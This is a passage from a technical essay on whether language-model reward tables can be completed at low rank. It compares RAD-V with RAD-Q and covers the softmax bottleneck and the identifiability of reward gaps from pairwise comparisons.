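The cells below the diagonal are all zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal cells, which is 1 whatever values fill the gaps. The rank is always 3. With 1,000 names, the table has 499,500 gaps among its million cells, and its minimal rank is 1,000. Rewards that depend strongly on the combination of context and token can therefore force a high rank even when nearly half the table is missing.

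The example depends on the exact zeros. *Typical and Generic Ranks in Matrix Completion* (Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn, 2018) studies tables whose observed values are random, so only the positions of the observed cells matter. Its results imply that if the same half of the 1,000-name table held random numbers, the table's minimal rank would be 500, the size of the largest square block with no gaps. If we erased the zeros and kept only the diagonal, the minimal rank would fall to 1.

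They also show when rank 1 is enough to fit random values. If each row and each column is drawn as a dot, and each observed cell as a line joining its row and column, rank 1 is enough only if the lines form no loops. In text, the smallest loop arises when two contexts have both occurred with the same two next tokens. This happens for common openings such as "I" and "You", but hardly ever for contexts fifty words long.

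### When is there only one completion?

A low minimal rank means that a simple completion exists. To recover the missing rewards we also need it to be the only one. Consider two tables:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ ? & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tables have minimal rank 1. In the first, we can put any nonzero number $a$ in one gap and $1/a$ in the other, so the missing cells could be 10 and 0.1, or −2 and −0.5. In the second, rank 1 requires the determinant to be zero, so the missing cell must be 6. Knowing that the rank is 1 therefore determines the second table but not the first.

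Counting explains the difference. In a typical table of rank $r$ with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns, we can choose $r$ rows and $r$ columns freely, and they determine everything else. The chosen rows have $r n_2$ cells, the chosen columns have $r n_1$, and $r^2$ cells belong to both, so the number of free numbers is

$$r(n_1 + n_2 - r).$$

A 2-by-2 table of rank 1 has three free numbers. Three observed cells can determine all of them, but two leave one undetermined, which is $a$ in the example.

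In *Matrix completion with deterministic pattern* (2018), Shapiro, Xie and Zhang apply this count to a table with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and 20,000 observed cells. A table of rank 10 has 19,900 free numbers, slightly too few to match 20,000 arbitrary values. A table of rank 11 has 21,879, about 1,900 more than the number of observed cells, so if the lowest rank that fits is 11 or more, many tables of that rank almost certainly fit. If the lowest rank is 10 or less, the observed values must satisfy exact relations, and an arbitrarily small error in one value can make a perfect fit at that rank impossible. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that a lowest-rank completion is rarely both unique and stable, and recommend fitting the observed cells approximately.

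For text, there are too few observations even at rank 1 if each context has only one recorded continuation, because $N$ contexts then give $N$ observations for $N + 50{,}256$ free numbers. At rank $r$, there can't be as many observations as free numbers unless the contexts average at least $r$ recorded continuations each.

A large total number of observations isn't enough either, because every row needs its own. Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015), in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, point out that nobody can complete a row with fewer than $r$ observed cells. Each row is a weighted sum of $r$ shared patterns, and finding $r$ weights takes $r$ observations. A row with exactly $r$ observed cells can be completed if we already know the patterns, but it doesn't help us find them, because some set of weights matches the observations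 under almost any patterns. Only rows with at least $r + 1$ observed cells provide evidence about the patterns.

A context with a single recorded continuation therefore does not help to discover structure, even if the true rank is 1. If the true rank is 2 or more, the context's other cells cannot be recovered. *Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling* (2018) gives a more general requirement of the same kind, which applies however the observed cells were chosen. If a table does not meet it, infinitely many other tables of the same or lower rank fit the observed cells equally well.

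### The classical conditions for recovery

Exact recovery is nevertheless possible in favourable cases. The best-known result is in Candès and Recht (2008), *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*. They begin with two obstacles. The first is a row or column with no observed cells, which can't be recovered, so every row and column needs at least one. The second is a table with a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 1, but a random sample of 90% of the cells will miss the 1 a tenth of the time, and the observed zeros then give no reason to suspect that it exists.

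They therefore make two assumptions beyond low rank. The observed cells must be a uniformly random sample, and the table must be incoherent, which means that its patterns are spread over many rows and columns. For a square table with $n$ rows, exact recovery then succeeds with high probability from about

$$C\, n^{1.2}\, r \log n$$

cells, where $C$ is a constant, as long as the rank is not too large. When $n$ is large, this is a small fraction of the $n^2$ cells. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, later brought the requirement close to the minimum that any method would need, up to logarithmic factors.

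A table's singular values measure the strengths of its independent patterns, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Finding the lowest rank directly is NP-hard, so Candès and Recht instead minimise the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, which a computer can do efficiently. Under their assumptions, this gives the same answer.

Many datasets contain only yes-or-no labels, like the positive and negative reviews used for RAD. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, extend the theory to this case. They assume that a cell with hidden value $M$ produces a "yes" with probability $\sigma(M)$ or some similar function. The observed cells are again a random sample, the table has approximately low rank, and no hidden value is larger than a known bound. The average squared error of their estimate is then at most a constant times

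$$\sqrt{\frac{r(n_1 + n_2)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels, once $m$ is large enough. Recovery is approximate, and it improves slowly. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels, and halving the typical error in a cell takes sixteen times as many. The constant also grows roughly exponentially with the bound on the hidden values, because labels that are nearly always "yes" contain little information about how large a value is.

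Without noise, the rewards could not be recovered even if every label were visible. For example, a table of ones and the table with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$ both have rank 1, and both would produce "yes" in every cell. The same problem arises when perfect annotators compare responses, because their labels depend only on the order of the rewards.

### Why text doesn't meet these conditions

Film ratings are the standard application of this theory, with one row for each viewer and one column for each film. When viewers rate more films, they fill more cells of the same table. With text, a new comment may share its first few words with earlier ones, but after that nearly every token begins a row that no other comment contains, so more data adds rows without filling a much larger share of the table.

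The observed cells are also far from a random sample. People chose the words in them, so they favour likely and grammatical continuations, and the choice of words is related to the label. Someone who opens with an insult will often add another, so the data may contain few polite continuations of that opening. The values aren't independent either, because a comment of 100 tokens has only one rating, which can fill up to 100 cells.

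With a vocabulary of 50,257, a theorem of Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues guarantees a unique completion with 99% probability if every context has about 200 observed cells in random positions. This result covers ranks up to about 98 and requires about five million contexts. Fewer observed cells might be enough, but most contexts in a dataset of comments have only one.

It is also doubtful that the table with a single 1 in the corner is incoherent, because a word that is harmless almost everywhere but offensive after one phrase produces nearly the same table.

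Finally, the contexts that matter most are often missing from the data. When a language model writes new text, it soon reaches a prefix that occurs nowhere in the training data. That prefix is an empty row, and no assumption about rank can fill it. A reward model can still score the continuations because its network computes scores from features that many contexts share. Relying on shared features is a different and stronger assumption than one about rank.

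In other areas, the learner can choose which cells to observe. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2024) considers a table of values with states as rows and actions as columns. Its algorithm first samples cells at random, uses them to estimate which rows and columns contain the most information, and then samples those more heavily. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of states plus the number of actions, not with their product. RAD used comments and reviews that already existed, but developers could do something similar to this algorithm for text by asking people, or an AI judge, to rate many continuations of the same context.

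### The measured ranks

Troshin and colleagues measured the rank of the training data and the rank of a trained reward model's scores. They used the results to motivate a faster reward model whose table has low rank by design.

For the training data, they looked for low-rank tables that fit the observed cells. Finding the minimal rank exactly is NP-hard, so they ran an approximate algorithm at several ranks and recorded the mean squared error. They left out contexts with only one continuation, because one extra pattern can account for all of them. The corresponding rank for the full dataset is therefore one higher than each rank in the table below.

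| Rank of the fit | Error, toxicity | Error, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every cell zero) | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

Both datasets thus fit within rank 256 at an error below 0.001. At that rank, the typical error is about 0.02 for sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.006 for toxicity. These ranks are upper bounds, since a better algorithm might find a good fit at a lower one.

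The fits are less informative than they look. Even if we choose 255 patterns at random, without looking at the labels, a row with 255 or fewer observed cells can match all of those cells exactly, because it has 255 weights to adjust. Only contexts with more than 255 different recorded continuations can conflict with the assumption of rank 255, and these are short, common openings. For almost every longer context, a good fit was certain whatever the labels were. Troshin and colleagues also measured the error on the cells they used for fitting. Predicting observed cells held out of the fit would be a more demanding test.

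The second measurement covers the scores a trained RAD model gives to all tokens, including those absent from the data. Troshin and colleagues drew random contexts from the training data, computed the score of every token in the vocabulary after each one, and estimated the rank of the resulting table. As they added contexts, the rank tended to stay below the model's dimension, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small, although the rank could in principle have reached 50,257.

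On the real data, RAD's reward model learned a simpler table than its network can represent. The model takes each candidate token as input and processes it through all its layers, so the table's rank can exceed the model's dimension. To check this, Troshin and colleagues trained one on an artificial version of the names table with 1,024 rows and a minimal rank of 1,024. It fitted the data with a mean squared error below 0.000005.

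However, the estimate counts only singular values above a cutoff, which software uses to separate real patterns from rounding errors. The cutoff is proportional to the size of the table, and for 50,257 columns in 32-bit arithmetic it is about 0.6% of the largest singular value. In a table of 10,000 contexts with a typical score of 0.1, the largest singular value is about 2,240 and the cutoff is about 13. A score 1 higher than expected for one token in one context would add a pattern with a singular value of about 1, far too small to count. Even the rule for 1,024 pairs of names could leave the measured rank of such a table almost unchanged, because each pair adds a separate pattern of about that size.

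The measured rank therefore describes the broad variation in the scores and could miss rare exceptions. In toxicity, those exceptions may be the important cases, such as an ordinary word that becomes a threat after a particular phrase. Troshin and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of toxicity need a high rank. Neither measurement can settle this, because almost any set of patterns would fit the cells used in one, and the network itself supplied the scores used in the other. To find out, researchers would need people to rate many continuations of the same contexts, including unlikely continuations, so that they could compute the rank of a block with no gaps.

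## What does a low-rank reward model gain and lose?

If a reward model's scores vary mostly along a few hundred patterns, a network that can represent only that many patterns might score tokens just as well and run faster. Troshin and colleagues tested this by changing how RAD scores candidate next tokens. They call the original method RAD-V and their own RAD-Q, after the value function and the Q-function.

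RAD-V runs the whole reward model separately for each candidate, whereas RAD-Q processes only the prefix. A single output layer then produces rewards for all 50,257 tokens, much as a language model produces its next-token scores.

### The RAD-Q formula

For a context $x'$ and a token $v$, the reward is

$$\hat r(v \mid x') = \underbrace{h(x') \cdot w}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{h(x') \cdot W e(v)}_{\text{effect of the token}} .$$

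Here $h(x')$ is the hidden representation of the context, a vector with $d$ entries, and $e(v)$ is the embedding, a vector of the same length that the model stores for each token. The learned parameters are $w$, a vector of $d$ weights, and $W$, a $d$-by-$d$ matrix. The baseline is a forecast from the prefix alone. The other term estimates how much the token changes that forecast, and it is bilinear, meaning linear in $h$ and in $e$ separately.

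Suppose $d$ is 2 and the context "You are" has $h = (1, 2)$. If $w = (0.1, 0.1)$, the baseline toxicity is 0.3. If $We(v)$ is $(-0.1, -0.05)$ for "kind" and $(0.1, 0.25)$ for "stupid", then "kind" lowers the forecast by 0.2 to 0.1, and "stupid" raises it by 0.6 to 0.9. The baseline helps fit the labels but has no effect on decoding, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's logit.

The limit on rank appears when we write $a(v) = w + We(v)$, which gives

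$$\hat r(v \mid x') = h_1(x')\,a_1(v) + \dots + h_d(x')\,a_d(v).$$

Each $a_i$ assigns one number to every token, so it is a vector with the same length as a row of the reward matrix. Every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ vectors, and the context determines only the weights. The rank of the matrix is therefore at most $d$, however complicated the computation of $h$ is. This limit is 768 for GPT-2 Small, and it does not apply to RAD-V.

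### The same limit in language models

A language model computes its raw next-token scores as products of $h(x')$ and a vector for each token, so a table of these scores also has rank at most $d$. Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) explains that a sufficiently flexible network can recover the true probabilities if $d$ is at least the rank they require, but no network can if $d$ is smaller. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that the bottleneck partly restricts models in practice.

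But matching every probability exactly is a strict requirement. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Two can be enough because, if the tokens' vectors sit at different points on a circle, a hidden representation that points towards one token gives it the highest score. Making the representation longer then brings that token's probability as close to 1 as we like.

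Extra dimensions help most when many next tokens are plausible. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) consider contexts after which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They show that representing every such distribution takes about $2k$ dimensions, so 768 dimensions are enough for any set of up to 384 tokens. They also trained small transformers on word sequences generated from statistics of children's stories. Increasing the embedding dimension improved predictions where many words could follow but made little difference where one word was nearly certain.

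The next-token frequencies in real text may not need a very high rank. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models and fitted a table of rank 2,560 directly to the frequencies of the tokens that followed. The fit was far closer than the predictions of even the largest Pythia models, so something other than the rank limit was making these models less accurate. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay this close with many more contexts. Contexts with few recorded continuations may also be easy to fit even if the language itself needs a high rank, because the theorem of Zucchet and colleagues shows that a model with 2,560 dimensions can represent a uniform distribution over any 1,280 tokens.

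Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured trained models' outputs over longer continuations, where the softmax bottleneck doesn't force a low rank, in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row of their table is an opening text, and each column is a later passage with a possible next token. The $i$th largest singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-0.536}$ for OLMo 7B, compared with $i^{-0.374}$ for an untrained model with one billion parameters. When the singular values fall faster than $i^{-1/2}$, an approximation of fixed rank can achieve a given relative accuracy however large the table grows.

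That number can still be very large. If the 0.536 law held exactly, capturing half the squared variation in an unlimited table would take about 9,000 patterns, and 90% would take tens of trillions. The table has much more structure than a random one, but a few hundred patterns don't reproduce it exactly. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes a similar measurement on OLMo 2 1B and also treats the low rank as approximate.

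A narrow output layer can also slow down learning. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with the same body and about two billion parameters each, but limited the output layer's rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The model limited to rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model limited to rank 32 with about one sixteenth of the data. The error signal covers the whole vocabulary but passes back through far fewer dimensions, and in existing models the output layer removed 95–99% of its magnitude. These results are for next-token prediction. RAD-Q learns from the reward of one recorded token at a time, with a squared loss, so the effect on it could differ.

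### RAD-Q against RAD-V

Troshin and colleagues used reward models based on GPT-2 Small to guide GPT-2 Large, and ones based on TinyLlama to guide the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. They trained a direct version of RAD-Q on the original human labels and a distilled version to reproduce the scores of a trained RAD-V model on the same kind of text.

For the toxicity test, the guided model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts. A classifier, Perspective API, scored them, and the main measure was the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. For sentiment, the model continued 2,500 negative, 5,000 neutral and 2,500 positive prompts, and another classifier counted the positive continuations. A larger language model computed perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text and roughly measures fluency.

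The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Large with 20 candidates per step, at values of $\beta$ that gave similar control. The sentiment column gives the share of continuations that were positive after negative prompts.

| Reward model | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity) | Positive | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 0.115 | 15.0 | 48.5% | 20.4 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 0.117 | 15.8 | 49.8% | 18.0 |
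| RAD-Q, direct | 0.113 | 25.3 | 47.2% | 23.1 |

The distilled version came close to RAD-V on toxicity and did slightly better on sentiment. The direct version lost substantial fluency under strong guidance, but not under weaker guidance. At a toxicity of about 0.185, its perplexity was 12.3, compared with 12.1 for RAD-V. With Llama 2, distilled RAD-Q again performed about as well as RAD-V.

Troshin and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because RAD-V supplies a single target for each cell, whereas the direct version has to average conflicting labels. If so, the gap between the two versions would come from training, since both have the same limit on rank. But distillation requires developers to train RAD-V, the slower model, first.

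These tests were unlikely to expose the rank limit, though, because it restricts a complete row of 50,257 rewards and decoding uses only 20 or 40 of them. If the candidates' vectors $a(v)$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any set of rewards, some $h$ gives the candidates those rewards. In 768 dimensions, 20 or 40 vectors will normally be independent. RAD-Q could still fail if training did not find a suitable $h$ for each context. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the low-rank model works for these tasks, but weak evidence that the true rewards have low rank.

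### One call or many

With $k$ candidates and a response of $L$ tokens, RAD-V processes $kL$ tokens and RAD-Q processes $L$. Both can cache their computations for the prefix, so neither has to reprocess it at every step.

How much time this saves depends on the implementation. Rashid and colleagues built FaRMA, a reward model that also scores the whole vocabulary at once. Summarizing Reddit posts with FaRMA took about 53 reward-model calls per response, compared with about 600 for methods that score ten candidates separately. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes instead of about 30. But Xu and colleagues found that their one-pass method, GenARM, took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS, which scores candidates with an ordinary reward model. The difference may be small because graphics processors can handle several candidates in parallel.

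Scoring every token at once also makes new training targets practical. FaRMA trains each prefix's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, so that the score reflects the best possible continuation. Finding that maximum takes one pass with this kind of output layer, while RAD-V's design requires a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

The FaRMA experiments also used a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, than GPT-2 (2019) or Llama 2 (2023). With FaRMA guiding the model, 100 summaries received an average reward of 2.05 from a separate reward model, compared with 1.15 to 1.56 for three methods that score candidates separately. FaRMA's training loss also differs from theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer.

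### Tokens that never follow a context in the data

RAD-Q gives a reward to every token after every context, although the data usually contain only one of them. Troshin and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the others towards the baseline. At each position in the training text, they draw a random token $v'$ from the vocabulary and add the square of its estimated effect to the loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{v'}\Big[\big(h(x') \cdot We(v')\big)^2\Big].$$

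In an experiment with distilled RAD-Q, this penalty lowered the rank of the reward matrix and improved fluency, while toxicity fell by about as much as without it. If the penalty were so strong that every token received the baseline, each row would contain one repeated value. The matrix would then have rank 1, and the reward model would leave the language model's probabilities unchanged. The penalty probably improves fluency by reducing unnecessary changes to those probabilities, with the lower rank as a by-product.

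When the data doesn't show a token following a particular phrase, the penalty amounts to assuming that the token probably doesn't change the forecast. This is sensible for most tokens, since a random word rarely makes a comment toxic. It is less safe for a rare insult, because the penalty pulls its reward towards the baseline too. The network can still recognise the insult from other contexts, and the frozen embeddings may help. Troshin and colleagues kept them fixed in the hope that rewards would generalise better to unseen tokens.

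### Does the log-probability form lose anything?

Xu and colleagues call GenARM's reward model an autoregressive reward model. It rewards each token with a log-probability, so the reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \ln \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the distribution the reward model learns, and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. To choose the next token, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by $\pi_r^{1/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

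Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof resembles the one for DPO but uses no reference model. If $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then $\log \pi_r(y \mid x)$ differs from $r(x,y)$ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Troshin and colleagues take this to mean that the V and Q forms are equivalent for a network that can represent any function. They reply that real networks have limited rank, which the theorem leaves out. The reply is compatible with the theorem, because a suitable $\pi_r$ can always exist even if a network with a given hidden dimension can't produce it exactly. How often the rank limit matters is still in dispute.

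The experiments on GenARM don't settle that question. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses to those of ARGS in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. But ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, where its scores mean little, so the result is better evidence about training than about rank. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also guided a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the larger model.

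Later methods have kept the log-probability form. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend it to several objectives at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, repeat the claim of full expressiveness and use a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They report that the guided models describe fewer things that are not in the image. They compare their method with other alignment methods, so they too do not test the effect of rank.

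Some evidence also supports RAD-V's design. Troshin and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2024), who compared both forms on language tasks and found that scoring candidates separately worked better.

### Which tasks should need a high rank?

Troshin and colleagues also trained RAD-Q on the artificial names table with a minimal rank of 1,024. RAD-V had fitted this table almost perfectly, but RAD-Q's mean squared error stayed above 0.0001.

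The rank limit explains why RAD-Q can't fit this table perfectly, but not why its error was that large. The version with three names has ones on the diagonal, zeros below it and gaps above it. The following table has rank 1, because each row is a multiple of the first:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100 & 10{,}000 \\ 0.01 & 1 & 100 \\ 0.0001 & 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It matches every recorded cell to within 0.01, and replacing 100 with a larger number makes the match as close as we like. It does this by filling the unrecorded cells with extreme values, which with 1,024 names would be far too large for a computer's usual number format. RAD-Q's error therefore reflects not only the limit on rank but also limits on the size of its numbers and on the solutions training can reach.

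Suppose annotators had rated every pair, with 1 for each correct surname and 0 for the others. Any table of rank 768 would have a mean squared error of at least about 0.00024. But one such table gives each correct surname a reward of 0.75 and the others rewards close to 0, so the correct surname would still have by far the highest reward. The rank limit distorts the sizes of the rewards well before it changes which token comes first.

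A low rank may therefore be enough for tasks with one right answer per context, even if that answer depends heavily on the context. A high rank should matter more when the set of allowed next tokens is large, irregular and changes with the context, or when the exact rewards of thousands of tokens matter at once. These cases would be more likely when sampling from the whole vocabulary than when choosing among 20 candidates.

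RAD-V may also have an advantage unrelated to rank. It can use all its layers to process a candidate token together with its context, whereas RAD-Q's layers process only the context before it scores every possible next token. To separate this from the effect of rank, researchers could vary the rank of RAD-Q's output layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed, as Godey and Artzi did with language models.

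## What decides the scores of responses that nobody compared?

A reward model can score a response that no annotator has seen because its scalar head applies the same weights to the hidden representation of every response. The numbers in that representation are the response's features. A new response therefore gets its score from features it shares with responses that annotators compared.

How far the comparisons determine that score depends on which features differed within the compared pairs.

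### Rewards that are linear in the features

Suppose the features are fixed and developers train only the head. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights, the reward and the gap between two responses are

$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y), \qquad r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \theta \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited verdicts on a pair determine only $\theta \cdot \delta$. Adding a vector $v$ to the weights $\theta$ therefore leaves the verdict probabilities for the compared pairs unchanged exactly when $v \cdot \delta = 0$ for every difference $\delta$ in the data. We call such a $v$ a free direction.

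The reward gap between two new responses is identifiable if their feature difference is a weighted sum of the feature differences in the data, because the gap is then the same weighted sum of known gaps. Otherwise, moving the reward's parameters along some free direction changes the new gap without changing any of the known gaps.

When a reward model is linear in 4,096 features, 4,096 suitable pairs are enough to determine its weights, and therefore the score gap between any two responses to any prompt. The pairs don't need to share any responses, whereas if each response had its own separate score, a chain of comparisons would have to connect the two responses. This depends on the true reward being linear in those features.

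### When the better answer is always longer

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, quality in points and length in hundreds of words. In every compared pair, one answer is a point better and 100 words longer than the other, and annotators prefer it 73% of the time. Every feature difference in the data is then $(1, 1)$ and every reward gap is 1, so the data determine only that the two weights add up to 1. The table shows four sets of weights that fit perfectly, with the reward gaps they imply for two kinds of pair that nobody compared.

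| Weight of quality | Weight of length | Gap if one answer is only longer | Gap if one answer is better but shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

A language model trained against the third set of weights would learn to pad its answers, and one trained against the fourth would learn to cut them short.

Training still settles on one set of weights. Each gradient step adds a multiple of an observed difference to the weights, so weights that start at zero stay proportional to $(1, 1)$ and end at 0.5 each. But if the network represents length more strongly, so that 100 extra words change the length feature by 3, the observed difference becomes $(1, 3)$ and training ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Quality then accounts for 0.1 of the gap and length for 0.9. The annotators' choices are the same in both cases, so the split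 comes from how strongly the network represented each feature before training on any comparisons.

A few pairs of equal length and unequal quality would remove the ambiguity.

### How many comparisons, and of which pairs?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what a limited number of verdicts reveals about linear rewards. They assume fixed, known features and a bound on the size of the features and weights. For an error $v$ in the weights and $n$ compared pairs, they use the measure

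$$\|v\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot \delta_i)^2},$$

which is the typical error in the gaps of the compared pairs. With $d$ features, the best-fitting weights have an error of at most about $C\sqrt{d/n}$ by this measure, with high probability. An error along a free direction has size zero here, so the guarantee allows it to be as large as the assumed bound on the weights permits.

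For a new pair with feature difference $\delta$, we multiply this bound by a factor that depends on how well the data cover $\delta$. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $\delta_i \delta_i^{\top}$ over the data, the factor is $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$. Suppose 99% of the pairs differ by $(1, 1)$, as before, and 1% differ only in quality. The factor is about 1 for another pair of the common kind, but 10 for a pair that differs only in quality, because only one comparison in a hundred separates quality from length. Since the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the second kind needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

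The result of training a language model depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses it might learn to write. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A rarely compared response can get too high a score by chance, and choosing the highest score favours such errors. Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which judges each response by the lowest reward that is still reasonably consistent with the data. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons if the data cover the best response, and no method can do much better in general.

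Neural networks are too complicated for this calculation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect, because it keeps the language model near responses like those in the data. They also point out that developers could find the pairs whose feature differences the data cover worst and ask annotators to compare those next.

Later theory uses the penalty. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires coverage only of language models close to the reference model, which is never a stronger requirement than coverage of every possible language model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) summarises results in which the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the penalised objective is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, if the data cover a single good language model.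 Under the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. This improvement is possible because the loss in the penalised objective is $\beta$ times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for small errors grows with the square of the error in the reward.

These rates still depend on some form of coverage. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that one earlier result of this kind relied on a coverage assumption too strong for real RLHF. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that strict coverage of the features is often missing in practice. It splits each feature vector into a part that the training data span and a remainder, and assumes that the remainder shrinks as developers collect more varied prompts. More prompts may well reduce the remainder, but in the example above,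 a million new prompts would leave the same free direction if the better answer were always the longer one.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The Arena estimates 130 scores, one per model, from 1.7 million comparisons, so each model takes part in more than 26,000 on average. Estimating $N$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A typical preference dataset has $N$ responses and only $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair.

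Statisticians have faced the same problem when rating sports teams that have hardly played. Since the 1970s, they have predicted a team's strength from features such as its line-up or funding. A reward model similarly predicts a response's score from features of its text.

Sun, Shen and Ton prove that this also works when the reward isn't linear. They train a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss on fixed embeddings, which are lists of features from a language model. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's reward differences approach the true ones. The proof assumes that the reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that preference rates are rarely extremely close to 0 or 1, and that training comes close to the best fit.

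The error bound shrinks far too slowly with more comparisons to explain why reward models work in practice. For an embedding with 4,096 entries and a reward function with smoothness 2 (roughly, bounded second derivatives), halving the bound takes at least $2^{1025}$ times as many comparisons, a number with more than 300 digits. The bound covers even the most complicated reward function allowed, so real rewards must depend on embeddings in a much simpler way, perhaps nearly linearly. The theorem also bounds only the average error over pairs like those in the training data, so errors on other kinds of pair could be large.

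### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton base their case for correct ranking on a property they call order consistency. A learned reward is order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward, even when the responses are to different prompts. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward satisfies this condition.

Developers can't check this directly because they see only annotators' noisy verdicts. The paper therefore proves that a model that agrees with annotators often enough also ranks most pairs correctly. But even at 99% agreement, the theorem guarantees the correct order for at most about 60% of pairs, and below 85% it guarantees nothing. On most datasets, annotators disagree with each other too much for any model to reach these levels of agreement.

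The practical proposal is to replace the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinary classification. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether the response won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Developers can then use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

Sun, Shen and Ton compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, generated by Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B with and without additional fine-tuning. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people, with error rates from 5% to 38%. They tested each approach with best-of-500 sampling, scored by the same kinds of reward model that supplied the labels. Classification usually gave better results, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

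Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so this test couldn't reveal the harm that inaccurate gaps between scores can do when developers train a language model on the rewards.

The experiments also compared responses to different prompts. In principle, such comparisons would determine the constants that ordinary data leave free for each prompt, but Sun, Shen and Ton were interested in them because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. In their model of annotators, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%. Cross-prompt comparisons improved the reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar.

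It is less clear that people could supply these labels, because annotators might not find it meaningful to say whether a recipe is better than a poem.

### Same data, different scores

Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, with the same pairs and the same loss, so that the two differ only in how they compute the reward. Comparing them therefore shows how that difference affects the scores of responses outside the training pairs. Several groups had found that implicit models rank unseen responses less accurately, and Razin and colleagues investigated why.

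Their argument follows a single training step, with the body of the network frozen. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the hidden representations of the chosen and rejected responses. In an explicit model, the step adds $\eta g\,(h_c - h_r)$ to the head, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g = \sigma(-\text{gap})$. The reward of any other response, with representation $h$, then changes by

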